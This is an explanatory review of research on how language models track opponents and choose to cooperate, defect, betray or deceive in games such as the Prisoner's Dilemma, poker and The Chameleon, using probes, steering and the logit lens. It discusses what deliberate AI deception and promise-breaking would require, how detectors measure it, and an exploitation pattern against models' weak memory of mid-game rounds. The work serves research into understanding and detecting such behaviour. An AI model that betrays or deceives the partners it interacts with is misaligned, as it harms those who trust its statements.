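# Strategic defection and deception in games: what language models represent internally and how training shapes it

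## What a model would need in order to betray on purpose

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and that developers then train to act as an assistant. Companies now also run these models as agents, which act for one user and encounter agents acting for other people, whose interests can conflict with that user's. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) mentions web crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and together knocked some of them offline. Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all of them do.

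Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers small, exact versions of such dilemmas. Researchers have language models play these games and count how often the models cooperate, cheat or break their word. These counts don't show why a model made a move, because the same selfish move can come from calculation, from a habit picked up in training text or from chance. Telling these apart requires looking inside the network while it plays, which outside researchers can do only with open-weight models, the ones anyone can download. Most evidence about internals therefore comes from open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while most evidence about the strongest models concerns only their behaviour.

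### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the common payoffs, citing Robert Axelrod's 1984 book on cooperation. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
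| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting therefore earns more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own). Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which earns them 3 each. A player can work out that defection is dominant from their own payoffs, without forming any opinion about the opponent, so one selfish move in a single round is poor evidence that a model has thought about the other player.

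When a game is repeated, a player's best move can depend on the opponent's strategy. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability β, and that the opponent plays "grim trigger", which means it cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, compare the total payoffs a player can expect from cooperating and from defecting.

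- Always cooperate: 3 + 3β + 3β² + … = 3/(1 − β)
- Defect now: 5 + β + β² + … = 5 + β/(1 − β)

Cooperation does at least as well when 3/(1 − β) ≥ 5 + β/(1 − β). Multiplying through by (1 − β) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4β, so β must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At β = 0.5, one more round follows on average, so a defector gains two points now and loses an average of two later. Jackson and colleagues treat β as a discount on future payoffs, which is mathematically equivalent. They also raise the temptation payoff from 5 to 10, which raises the threshold to 7/9.

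The threshold also depends on the partner's strategy. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, punishes a single defection for only one round. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, so steady cooperation does at least as well only if 3 + 3β ≥ 5, or β ≥ 2/3. Forgiving partners are easier to exploit. Against a partner who always defects, no value of β makes cooperation worthwhile.

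In theory, a known last round undoes all of this. In a ten-round game, nothing that happens in round ten can be punished later, so both players defect. Both can foresee that, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, makes constant defection the only equilibrium that holds at every point in the game. But it requires each player to be certain that the other reasons this way, and to stay certain even after watching the other cooperate for eight rounds. A slight doubt can make it rational to cooperate for most of the game. People do roughly that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones until the last few rounds. A patient cheat does best by cooperating early and defecting late, and whether current models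 play this way is an empirical question.

### Defection, betrayal and deception

*Defection* means choosing the move that raises one's own payoff at the other player's expense. For example, one of two strangers might defect in a single round played without communicating, when neither has promised anything. *Betrayal* is defection that breaks a promise or an established pattern of cooperation, such as defecting in round nine after eight rounds of mutual cooperation. *Deception* means causing another player, for one's own gain, to believe something that the deceiver represents as false. For example, a player who is set to defect writes "I will cooperate", and the partner believes it, cooperates and gets a payoff of 0.

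Betrayal and deception can occur separately. Someone who promises sincerely, reconsiders and then defects has betrayed a partner without deceiving them, while a poker player who bluffs deceives the table without betraying anyone. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, holds that a liar invites trust by vouching for a statement and betrays that trust by making it falsely. On this view, two hardened negotiators who both expect false claims about their best price are not lying to each other when they make them. Deception also doesn't require words. The encyclopedia's example is a person who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. In a repeated game, a long run of cooperation can similarly mislead a partner.

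The traditional philosophical definition also requires that the deceiver cause the false belief intentionally, but AI researchers disagree about how to treat this requirement. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sets intention aside and counts any signal that produces a false belief and benefits the system. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) keeps intention but defines it through behaviour. In its definition, the deceiver intentionally causes the other's decision, the other holds a false belief, and the deceiver does not hold that belief. Its example is a war game in which a weak army stands its ground because the enemy's best policy is to attack only an army that retreats.

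The looser definition is useful for preventing harm, but it also covers many accidental cases. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the result is a plan to trade and conceal it, but the mechanism doesn't connect the concealment to any advantage. Similarly, a player that flipped one coin for its promise and another for its move would promise cooperation and then defect in a quarter of its games.

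Shkolnikov's remedy is to compare falsehoods that benefit the model with falsehoods that do not. For example, a model that has made an illicit trade protects its gains by denying it, whereas a model that has made no such trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If the model favours only the beneficial falsehood, the advantage is probably part of the cause. The comparison should use the scores the model assigns to each possible answer, since random sampling sometimes picks an answer the model rated low. Even if the result is positive, the strategy may have come from the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that language models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The source of the strategy matters for claims about the model's own goals, but much less for the betrayed partner, who receives 0 either way.

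*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) separates what a system can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity). An experiment that instructs a model to betray its partner measures capability, while one that explains the rules and leaves the model free to choose measures propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add that more capability always helps, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong for the task. They therefore model the chance of success as highest within an ideal band and lower on either side. Readiness to defect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma fits this model fairly well, because a player that never defects is easy to exploit and one that always defects never earns the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation.

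### Four requirements

To betray on purpose, a model has to do the following.

1. Represent the payoffs and the opponent: what each move earns, and what the other player is likely to do.
2. Convert this into a choice, so that different payoffs or a different opponent would change the move.
3. Hold an intended move that differs from the stated one, at the time of the statement.
4. Do so consistently over many rounds, long enough to build trust and to choose when to break it.

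A model can fail any of these requirements and still produce a transcript that looks like deliberate betrayal. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma may appear so often in its training text that the model repeats a familiar answer. Piche and colleagues guarded against this by removing the game's name from their prompts and relabelling the moves A and B.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports weaknesses both in how language models represent a game, which means turning observations into beliefs, and in how they act on it, which means turning beliefs into actions. The paper uses "internal belief" to mean the most accurate information about a hidden fact of the game that a simple classifier can decode from the network when the model is about to move. The term does not imply belief in the human sense.

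The hidden intention is harder to identify. With fixed parameters, a standard language model's internal state depends only on the text so far. Shkolnikov considers a user who tells a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". If the model always picks its highest-scoring word up to and including "DONE", every run reaches the same state. If the user then asks for the number and random sampling produces 7 in one run and 3 in another, neither run contained its number beforehand. Likewise, two runs with identical text up to and including a promise cannot hide different plans, even if one later keeps the promise and the other breaks it. The state at the promise can still hold a leaning toward defection, and researchers should look for that leaning. If a model first writes out private reasoning, its plan can vary between runs because the plan is in the text.

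### Reading and changing activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, and the numbers that each layer computes are the model's activations. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the main channel between layers as a residual stream. Each layer reads the current vector x, computes something from it and adds the result back:

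x(next) = x + f(x)

The stream is thus a running sum, stored for each token as a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Information that one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Much work on activations assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that moving along it means more of the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this holds for many features but fails for some. For example, language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle.

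A **probe** is a small classifier that reads a given fact from a model's activations. It usually computes a weighted sum of the entries and converts it to a probability, p = σ(w·x + b), where the weights w and the offset b are learned in training. Sobotka and colleagues generated many games with randomly drawn hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or private card. They recorded activations from the middle layers at the last token before the model moved, then trained probes on some games and tested them on others, leaving the language model unchanged. To check that the probes were not computing the answers themselves, they gave the same kind of classifier only the raw numbers from the prompt, and it stayed near chance at finding the Nash equilibrium.

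Researchers often score probes by **AUC**, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. If a probe for broken promises has an AUC of 0.9, and we pick one broken and one kept promise at random, it will score the broken one higher nine times out of ten. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUC measures only ranking, a probe with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms if its user sets the cut-off too low.

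Both high and low probe scores can mislead. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) trained a probe to distinguish two kinds of game history, and it was perfectly accurate at every layer. They note that the task was trivial because the opponent had made the same move in every round of a given history. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, which showed that the network did track the board.

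**Steering** means changing a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction v by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and taking the difference. They then added a multiple of v to the residual stream as the model processed a game. They also used clamping, a stricter version that sets the amount of v in the stream to a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged. Random directions serve as a control because a large enough push in any direction may disturb the output.

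The **logit lens** shows what a model would output if it stopped at a middle layer, and it needs no training. A transformer ends with a fixed step that converts the last layer's vector into scores for every possible next token, and the lens applies that step to a middle layer's vector instead. In a game, researchers can use it to track the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" layer by layer. However, middle layers may encode information differently from the last one, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the method unreliable on models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo.

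### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to choose. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this with synthetic tasks, where probes recovered properties with high accuracy even though the task did not require them.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers, with only two layers, to close nested brackets in the right order, as in ([{}]). Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the directions that carried this information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single connection from a closing bracket back to the bracket it had to match reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared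 with 1.4 for a random connection. Further tests suggested that the depth information did help to set up that connection, but a probe score alone would still have pointed to the wrong part of the mechanism.

Decoding "my opponent will cooperate" from a game-playing model's activations is evidence for the first requirement, that the model has this information, but leaves open the second, that the information affects its move. Researchers can test the second by removing or changing the information and checking whether the move changes. Shkolnikov observes that steering a model to be less truthful shows that the intervention can control truthfulness, but not that the model ordinarily lies because lying misleads someone.

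### The stages of training

A model's readiness to defect can change at several stages of training. The first is *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a *base model*, which can plausibly continue almost any document, including a story about a swindler. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by *reinforcement learning*, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers vary these steps and sometimes repeat or mix them. Anyone with access to the weights can then *fine-tune* the assistant further, on a narrow set of examples or on a game itself.

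Piche and colleagues attribute current models' cooperative habits to post-training, and they find that further reinforcement learning that rewards each player's own score pushes models toward defection. To tell which training stage produced a habit, researchers need to test the same model on the same games before and after each stage, because testing only the finished assistant is not enough.

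## Tracking the opponent and acting on what is tracked

To exploit an opponent deliberately, a player has to estimate what the opponent will do and choose its move based on that estimate. Sobotka and colleagues examined these two steps separately in three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The models' activations usually held a good estimate of the opponent, but the models played considerably worse than that estimate would have allowed.

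### Three games with something hidden

In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between moves A and B. The payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 10, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability. The prompt lists the payoffs and up to 30 rounds of past moves, and the model has to work out from those moves how the opponent plays.

The second game was an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker. Three copies of a model each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card among those still in the game wins. The third game, The Chameleon, is a party game. Four copies of a model see a list of 16 words. Three know which one is the secret word, while the fourth, the chameleon, has to bluff. Each player gives a one-word clue, then all four vote on who the chameleon is.

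These games test whether a model can track another player's behavior and respond to it, which betrayal also requires. They provide little evidence of a model's willingness to betray, because random payoffs produce a Prisoner's Dilemma only about once in 144 draws and an opponent with a fixed strategy never retaliates.

### Reading the opponent from the activations

The researchers generated 4,000 matrix games to train and test a linear probe for the opponent's strategy. They used 65% for training, 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and 20% for the final test. They also gave each model the same history and asked it to estimate the opponent's strategy in words.

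The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The statements were more accurate for the fifth, the secret word. The researchers had no trained probe for the secret word and instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's own vectors for the candidate words. The exception may therefore only reflect a weak method of measurement.

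The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the strategy probe was trained on 2,600 games with the correct answers attached, while the model answered in words without such training. A gap between a probe's output and a model's stated answer is therefore not, by itself, evidence of concealment.

A probe can also do the inference itself. If the activations merely stored the list of past moves, a linear probe could count the A's and report a frequency that the model had never computed. The researchers tested for this with a control that used only the raw payoffs and moves. The control failed on the Nash equilibrium and stayed near chance on the opponent's type, meaning which of two described opponents the model was facing, so the network must have done some of the inference for those facts. On the opponent's strategy, however, the control came close to the probe, so the probe may be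 decoding little more than a tally of moves. The paper's main result about payoffs depends on the strategy variable.

Instruction tuning does not seem to be the main cause of the gap between activations and statements, because the base versions of Qwen3 8B and 14B mostly showed it too. The gap also persisted when the researchers presented the matrix game as a chief executive's choice between business strategies.

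### Longer inferences and longer games

The researchers next made the opponent's type harder to infer. In the easiest version, the prompt stated how often each type played A, so the model only had to compare two numbers with the history. Probes on the larger models identified the type with accuracy above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. In the next version, each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, and accuracy fell below 0.65. In the hardest version, the types differed in their payoffs, so the model first had to derive how each type would play. Accuracy levelled off or fell further, in some cases almost to chance.

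A more flexible probe, with two hidden layers, showed the same decline. The information had therefore not simply taken a form that a linear probe cannot detect. But the three versions differ in more than the number of steps, so the decline does not isolate the effect of an extra step.

Models also retain some rounds better than others. In round 15 of the matrix game, a probe on Llama could read the opponent's first and latest moves almost perfectly after about 20 passes through the probe's training data. It needed more passes for the moves in between, and the most for those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could exploit this by cooperating at first, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. This is a conjecture, because a move that is harder to decode may still affect how the model plays.

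The last test of tracking concerns how beliefs change with evidence. Suppose that one type of opponent plays A with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3, and that both types are equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

new odds = old odds × 0.8/0.3 = 1 × 2.67 = 2.67

Odds of 2.67 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2.67/3.67, or about 0.73, that the opponent is the first type. If the opponent then plays B, multiplying the odds by 0.2/0.7 lowers them to about 0.76, a probability of 0.43. Each A adds the same amount to the log odds, ln(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98, regardless of the round.

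Sobotka and colleagues compared the change in the decoded log odds after each move with the change Bayes' rule prescribes. For Llama, the two were closely correlated and about equal in size in early rounds, but the decoded changes later became too small. If they were half the correct size, for example, the first A above would raise the probability only to 0.62. The correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. A model that strategically betrays its partner late in a game would be relying on its estimate of the partner when that estimate responds least to new evidence.

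### What the other player believes

Deception requires forecasting a partner's move and also some representation of what the partner believes. Psychologists study this second ability, called theory of mind, with stories in which a character misses an important event. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. If Noor does not see the swap, she still believes that the pitcher contains oat milk.

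Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B stories like this, each followed by a statement about the world. They trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true, but only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers predicted whether the character believed it, with an accuracy above 80%.

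The researchers then steered the best heads toward the combination "the character believes this, but it is false". The table shows how often each model correctly answered questions about what the character believed.

| | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| **Mistral-7B, steered** | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
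| **DeepSeek-7B** | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| **DeepSeek-7B, steered** | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Steering along random directions had almost no effect. Steering along the chosen direction improved Mistral's performance substantially, which is good evidence that the direction influences its answers about beliefs. DeepSeek improved on one kind of story and got worse on the other, so steering mostly changed which mistakes it made.

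*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how the information travels through a larger model, Llama-3-70B. In the test stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. As the model reads, it marks each character, container and drink as first or second, and it stores the character's and container's marks alongside the matching drink. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model first retrieves the mark "second drink" and then the word "coffee". The paper calls each retrieval a lookback.

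The evidence comes from copying activations between stories. Suppose the answer to the original question is "coffee", the second drink in its story, and the answer in another story is "tea", the first drink. Copying the last token's activations from the tea story after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying them from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is wrong for both questions. The middle layers therefore carried the answer's position, which the model later converted into a word. When a story also says that one character can watch the other, a further lookback brings in what the observed character did. The researchers used only stories that the model answered correctly, so the findings explain how it succeeds but not how often.

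This bookkeeping would be useful for many texts that don't involve minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared how Qwen2.5-14B handles three kinds of outdated record: a character's false belief about where a food truck was, a photograph taken before the truck moved, and a Python variable holding a copy of a list that the program later changed. Largely the same attention heads responded in all three cases, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.90 between their patterns of influence. A steering direction taken from the photographs even shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one taken from the belief stories.

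Sahin and colleagues caution that circuits specific to beliefs may also exist. Still, a general mechanism for outdated records could be enough to represent that a partner is mistaken. The harder part in a game is finding out what the partner believes, because the model has to infer it from moves instead of being told who saw what, as in a story. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of other people's beliefs also shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while those of the all-knowing view are fairly stable. The paper also notes that models that correctly predict another person's mental state do not always act accordingly.

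### From the estimate to the move

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the decoded information influences play by using the probe's weights as a steering vector. In a matrix game, they pushed the activations toward a different estimate of the opponent's strategy. Their target was how the model played when the opponent actually used that strategy. Steering moved the model's play closer to the target in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%, so the influence in matrix games is real but weak. In poker, they pushed the models toward the belief that an opponent held a higher card, and gpt-oss 20B moved closer to the target only about half the time.

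A second test uses the decoded probability p that the opponent will play A to calculate which move has the higher expected payoff, without changing the activations. Suppose A yields 9 against A and 1 against B, while B always yields 4. The expected payoff of A is then 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p, which is higher than 4 when p is above 0.375. The researchers did this calculation for 1,000 games, and in about 95% of them the calculated move had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. For Llama, following the decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's strategy exactly. Llama's actual play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement from random to optimal play.

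The 95% figure counts every gain, however small, so a rule that never picks the worse move slightly outperforms a model that gives that move even a 2% chance. The conclusion still held when the researchers replaced each model's probabilities with its single most likely move, but the 34.4% figure better indicates how large the problem is.

The shortfall can also come from failures to read the payoff table, as well as failures to use a belief about the opponent. In about half of all random two-move games, one move gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, as defection does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper's sample prompt is one of these games: B yields 9.6 or 7.9, while A yields only 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to compare the payoffs, regardless of what it believes about the opponent. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play considerably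 but did not reliably raise their payoffs, which suggests that making the information easier to find is not enough.

One cause is a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best response to Llama's decoded belief, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was best, the probability of B was much lower and varied widely. After the researchers swapped the labels, the bias followed the letter A and not the option listed first. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced the bias. Some experiments replace "cooperate" and "defect" with A and B to avoid familiar answers, as Piche and colleagues did. Such experiments need to swap the labels between games, because if defection is always called A, a bias toward the letter will look like a preference for defection.

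Some smaller models hardly respond to the game. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) compares three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters with a near-equilibrium strategy in five games of hidden information, including two small forms of poker. The paper examines 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium strategy varied its move with the situation. In 10 of these, the model always made the same move. This is partly an effect of always taking the model's top-scoring answer, since such cases became much rarer with a little random sampling.

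Kingston and colleagues also asked the models for their beliefs in a separate prompt. Where play varied, the Qwen and Mistral models chose a best response to their stated belief 19 and 17 percentage points more often than chance. The OLMo model did so slightly less often than chance. Since the belief and the move came from separate prompts, a mismatch could mean that the model did not act on its belief or that its belief differed between the prompts.

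Models can also play well when probes decode the opponent's type poorly. Sobotka and colleagues repeated their test of the opponent's type, this time giving the models the payoffs in every version. The share of best responses and the accuracy of the probes both fell from the first version to the second. But in the third version, where decoding was worst, the share of best responses rose to 0.94 for Llama and 0.86 for Qwen3, higher than in the first. The authors suggest that the models may have based their choices directly on the past moves and payoffs, without representing a type. Alternatively, the extra descriptions of strategies in the first two versions may have misled them.

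The scoring could also contribute. The third version implies that each type plays the equilibrium strategy for its own payoffs. When that strategy mixes A and B, the other player earns the same on average from either choice. In the paper's sample prompt, an opponent of the first type would play A about 50.5% of the time, and both replies would earn about 6.4 points on average. If ties like this count as best responses, a high score does not require skilful play.

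### Whether a decoded variable is a belief

Some philosophers require more than accuracy before they call something inside a network a belief. The standards that Sobotka and colleagues discuss include coherence, uniformity (roughly, that the representation works the same way across subjects) and use in guiding behaviour. Their decoded variables are often accurate, but they become less coherent as a game goes on, and steering them has only a modest effect on moves.

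The paper responds that such standards arose largely because researchers often lack a known right answer to check against. A game supplies one, so the paper judges an internal belief mainly by its accuracy. Its definition does not assume that the model uses the belief. The paper uses only linear probes because each component that reads the residual stream begins with a linear operation, so the next step of the computation can access whatever a linear probe can recover.

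Steering may have had little effect because the probe found only one part of a richer representation that controls the move. The paper treats this as one possible explanation of the gap between beliefs and actions. Either way, accurate information was available and the move did not reflect it. Layer-by-layer probing supports the claim that the information was available, since probes could still read the hidden facts in the late layers, where the model selects its move. For Llama, decoding of the opponent's type improved suddenly around layer 30, shortly before the upcoming move became more predictable in layers 35 to 40.

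This reply supports the claim that the models waste information, but it is weaker evidence that they form an estimate and then ignore it. The payoff result uses the opponent's strategy, which a simple tally of past moves predicts almost as well. The models' own statements are better evidence, because the models also failed to play the best response to the estimates they had stated. The difference matters for deception because a deceiver must treat a statement as false when choosing what to say, and a probe alone cannot show that a model does this.

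### Frontier models and written reasoning

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the verbal parts of their study, which need no access to activations, with three models dating from between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out their reasoning before answering, and GPT-5.4 mini did not.

The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs in almost every task. They even did better when the opponent's strategy depended on the colour of the round, apparently because they could use the extra evidence from the colours. Their updating still drifted from Bayes' rule, though more slowly, and their preference for a letter mostly disappeared. GPT-5.4 mini kept one, but for B.

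The researchers also compared GPT-5.4 mini's play with the best response to its own stated beliefs. In two-move games, the best response would have earned more in only 8.5% of cases, so the gap between beliefs and play had nearly closed. With three moves to choose from, the figure rose to 28.1%. The open-weight findings should therefore not be assumed to apply fully to frontier models, although some of the gap returned in a slightly larger game.

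Work on a smaller reasoning model suggests that writing helps the model choose moves that fit its beliefs, without making those beliefs more precise. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a grid with a key and a locked door. There was no opponent, but the researchers could measure how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the decoded belief, using position values inferred from the model's own choices. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268. Over the same period, the decoded belief became less precise, and the probe's accuracy in naming the model's exact square fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

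Editing the written text also changed the move far more often than editing the activations. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched its move every time if its original move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was at least 0.95. Steering the activations toward a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. They note that other edits might work better. But for a model that reasons in writing, the text may be a better place than a single layer to look for the link between an estimate and a move.

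The open-weight models in the matrix games often had good information and used it poorly. GPT-5.4 showed nearly the opposite pattern in hide-and-seek. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a game with two hiding places, in which the seeker wins by choosing the hider's place. The opponents were programs that learned from the model's moves, so the researchers knew exactly what each opponent expected the model to do next. When they gave GPT-5.4 this information, it chose the best move in 96.3% of decisions, compared with 66.7% without it. The test covered only 54 decisions in each condition.

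GPT-5.4 was much worse at inferring the same information from past moves. In a separate test, its reports of what the opponent expected had about twice the squared error of a constant guess. Asking for these reports also did not clearly improve its predictions of the opponent's next move. The opponents here kept adapting, unlike the fixed ones in the matrix games, which makes the inference much harder. This inference is also closer to the one betrayal requires, since a player choosing when to defect needs to know when the partner expects cooperation.

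## Internal directions that push a model toward cooperating or defecting

In the matrix games of the previous section, a model's estimate of its opponent only weakly influenced its move, so something else must determine much of the choice. One candidate is a general tendency toward cooperation or self-interest that a model brings to any game and that might appear as a direction in its activations. Several researchers have looked for such directions and pushed models along them, often with large effects. It is much less clear what the directions represent. A push that makes a model answer "Cooperate" could act on a representation of cooperating, or it could just make the model more likely to produce that word.

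### A late swing toward "Cooperate"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied four open-weight assistants: Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. Each played 50-round games against a copy of itself, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the prompt required a one-word answer, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, while the 8B model defected in about 98% of rounds.

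The paper expresses such results as a distance from the Nash equilibrium. A player who cooperates in a share p of rounds has the strategy (p, 1 − p), while the equilibrium strategy is (0, 1), so the two differ by (p, −p). If both players cooperate equally often, the distance is

√(p² + p² + p² + p²) = 2p

Zero therefore means constant mutual defection, and 2 means constant mutual cooperation.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to the 8B model and compared "Cooperate" with "Defect" at each of its 32 layers. "Defect" was ahead in the middle layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose sharply, reaching 0.952 at layer 30, before the last layer cut it to 0.393. They interpret this as the model computing the equilibrium move and a "cooperative override" then suppressing it, though in this case not quite enough to make the model cooperate. The late rise in "Cooperate" also appears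 in the base model, before any assistant training.

The first half of that interpretation is open to doubt. The prompt names the game and includes the line "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal" (Pareto optimal means that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other). A lean toward defection in the middle layers may therefore just reflect the prompt's wording, and the paper acknowledges this confound. The logit lens can also give misleading results for middle layers.

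The second half has a problem too. The paper's first version, from May 2026, reported similar late swings in three other games. One was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither move is cooperative, yet the late layers swung to "Heads", with a probability of 72%. The late layers may just be where this model settles on a preferred word, which happens to be the cooperative one in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

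### Clamping one direction

The lens only observes. To show that a direction in the residual stream controls the choice, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos clamped it. If v is a direction of length 1, then h·v is the amount of v in the activations h, and clamping replaces that amount with a fixed number c:

h(new) = h − (h·v)v + cv

Clamping sets the amount of v in the stream to a chosen value c. With c = 30, it adds 26 units if the stream contains 4, and 40 if the stream contains −10. Clamping at layer 22 with c = −30 lowered the probability of cooperation from about 0.39 to 0.000, and c = +30 raised it to 0.925.

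These numbers compare only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect", rescaled to add up to 1, so they don't show what the model would actually write. Clamping reliably changes the relative probability of the two words, but the continuations printed in the paper contain neither. Without intervention, the model continued the prompt with "Please respond with your answer. I", and with cooperation clamped high, it wrote "Please make a decision, and we". It probably went on writing instructions because the researchers fed in the prompts as plain text, without the formatting that marks a user's turn.

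A bigger difficulty is that repeating the extraction did not recover the direction used in the main experiments. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extracted the direction again three times from contrasting sets of prompts. The three new directions agreed almost perfectly with one another, with cosine similarities of 0.98 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), but their similarity to the original was between −0.011 and −0.016. Llama-3-8B's stream has 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, either positive or negative, so the original is about as close to the new directions as a random direction would be.

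The table gives the probability of cooperation when each direction is clamped.

| Direction | c = −30 | c = +30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| **Re-extracted, first** | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| **Re-extracted, second** | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| **Re-extracted, third** | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| **Random, first** | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| **Random, second** | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| **Random, third** | 0.858 | 0.038 |

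At a steering strength of c = +30, two of the three re-extracted directions left the cooperation rate well below the unsteered model's 0.39. Steering along them produced near-total cooperation only at a strength at which the original direction turned the model's text into gibberish.

The random directions are an equally serious problem for the paper, which dismisses them as erratic and inconsistent in sign even though a random direction has no correct sign. With its sign reversed, the third one moves cooperation from 0.038 to 0.858, which is most of the original direction's range. Three random directions are too few to tell how common this is, but it looks as though a push of this size can often change which of two words the model chooses, whatever the direction represents. The original direction has the widest range, so it clearly affects the answer to some extent. What it represents is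 an open question, because the procedure that should define it now gives a different result.

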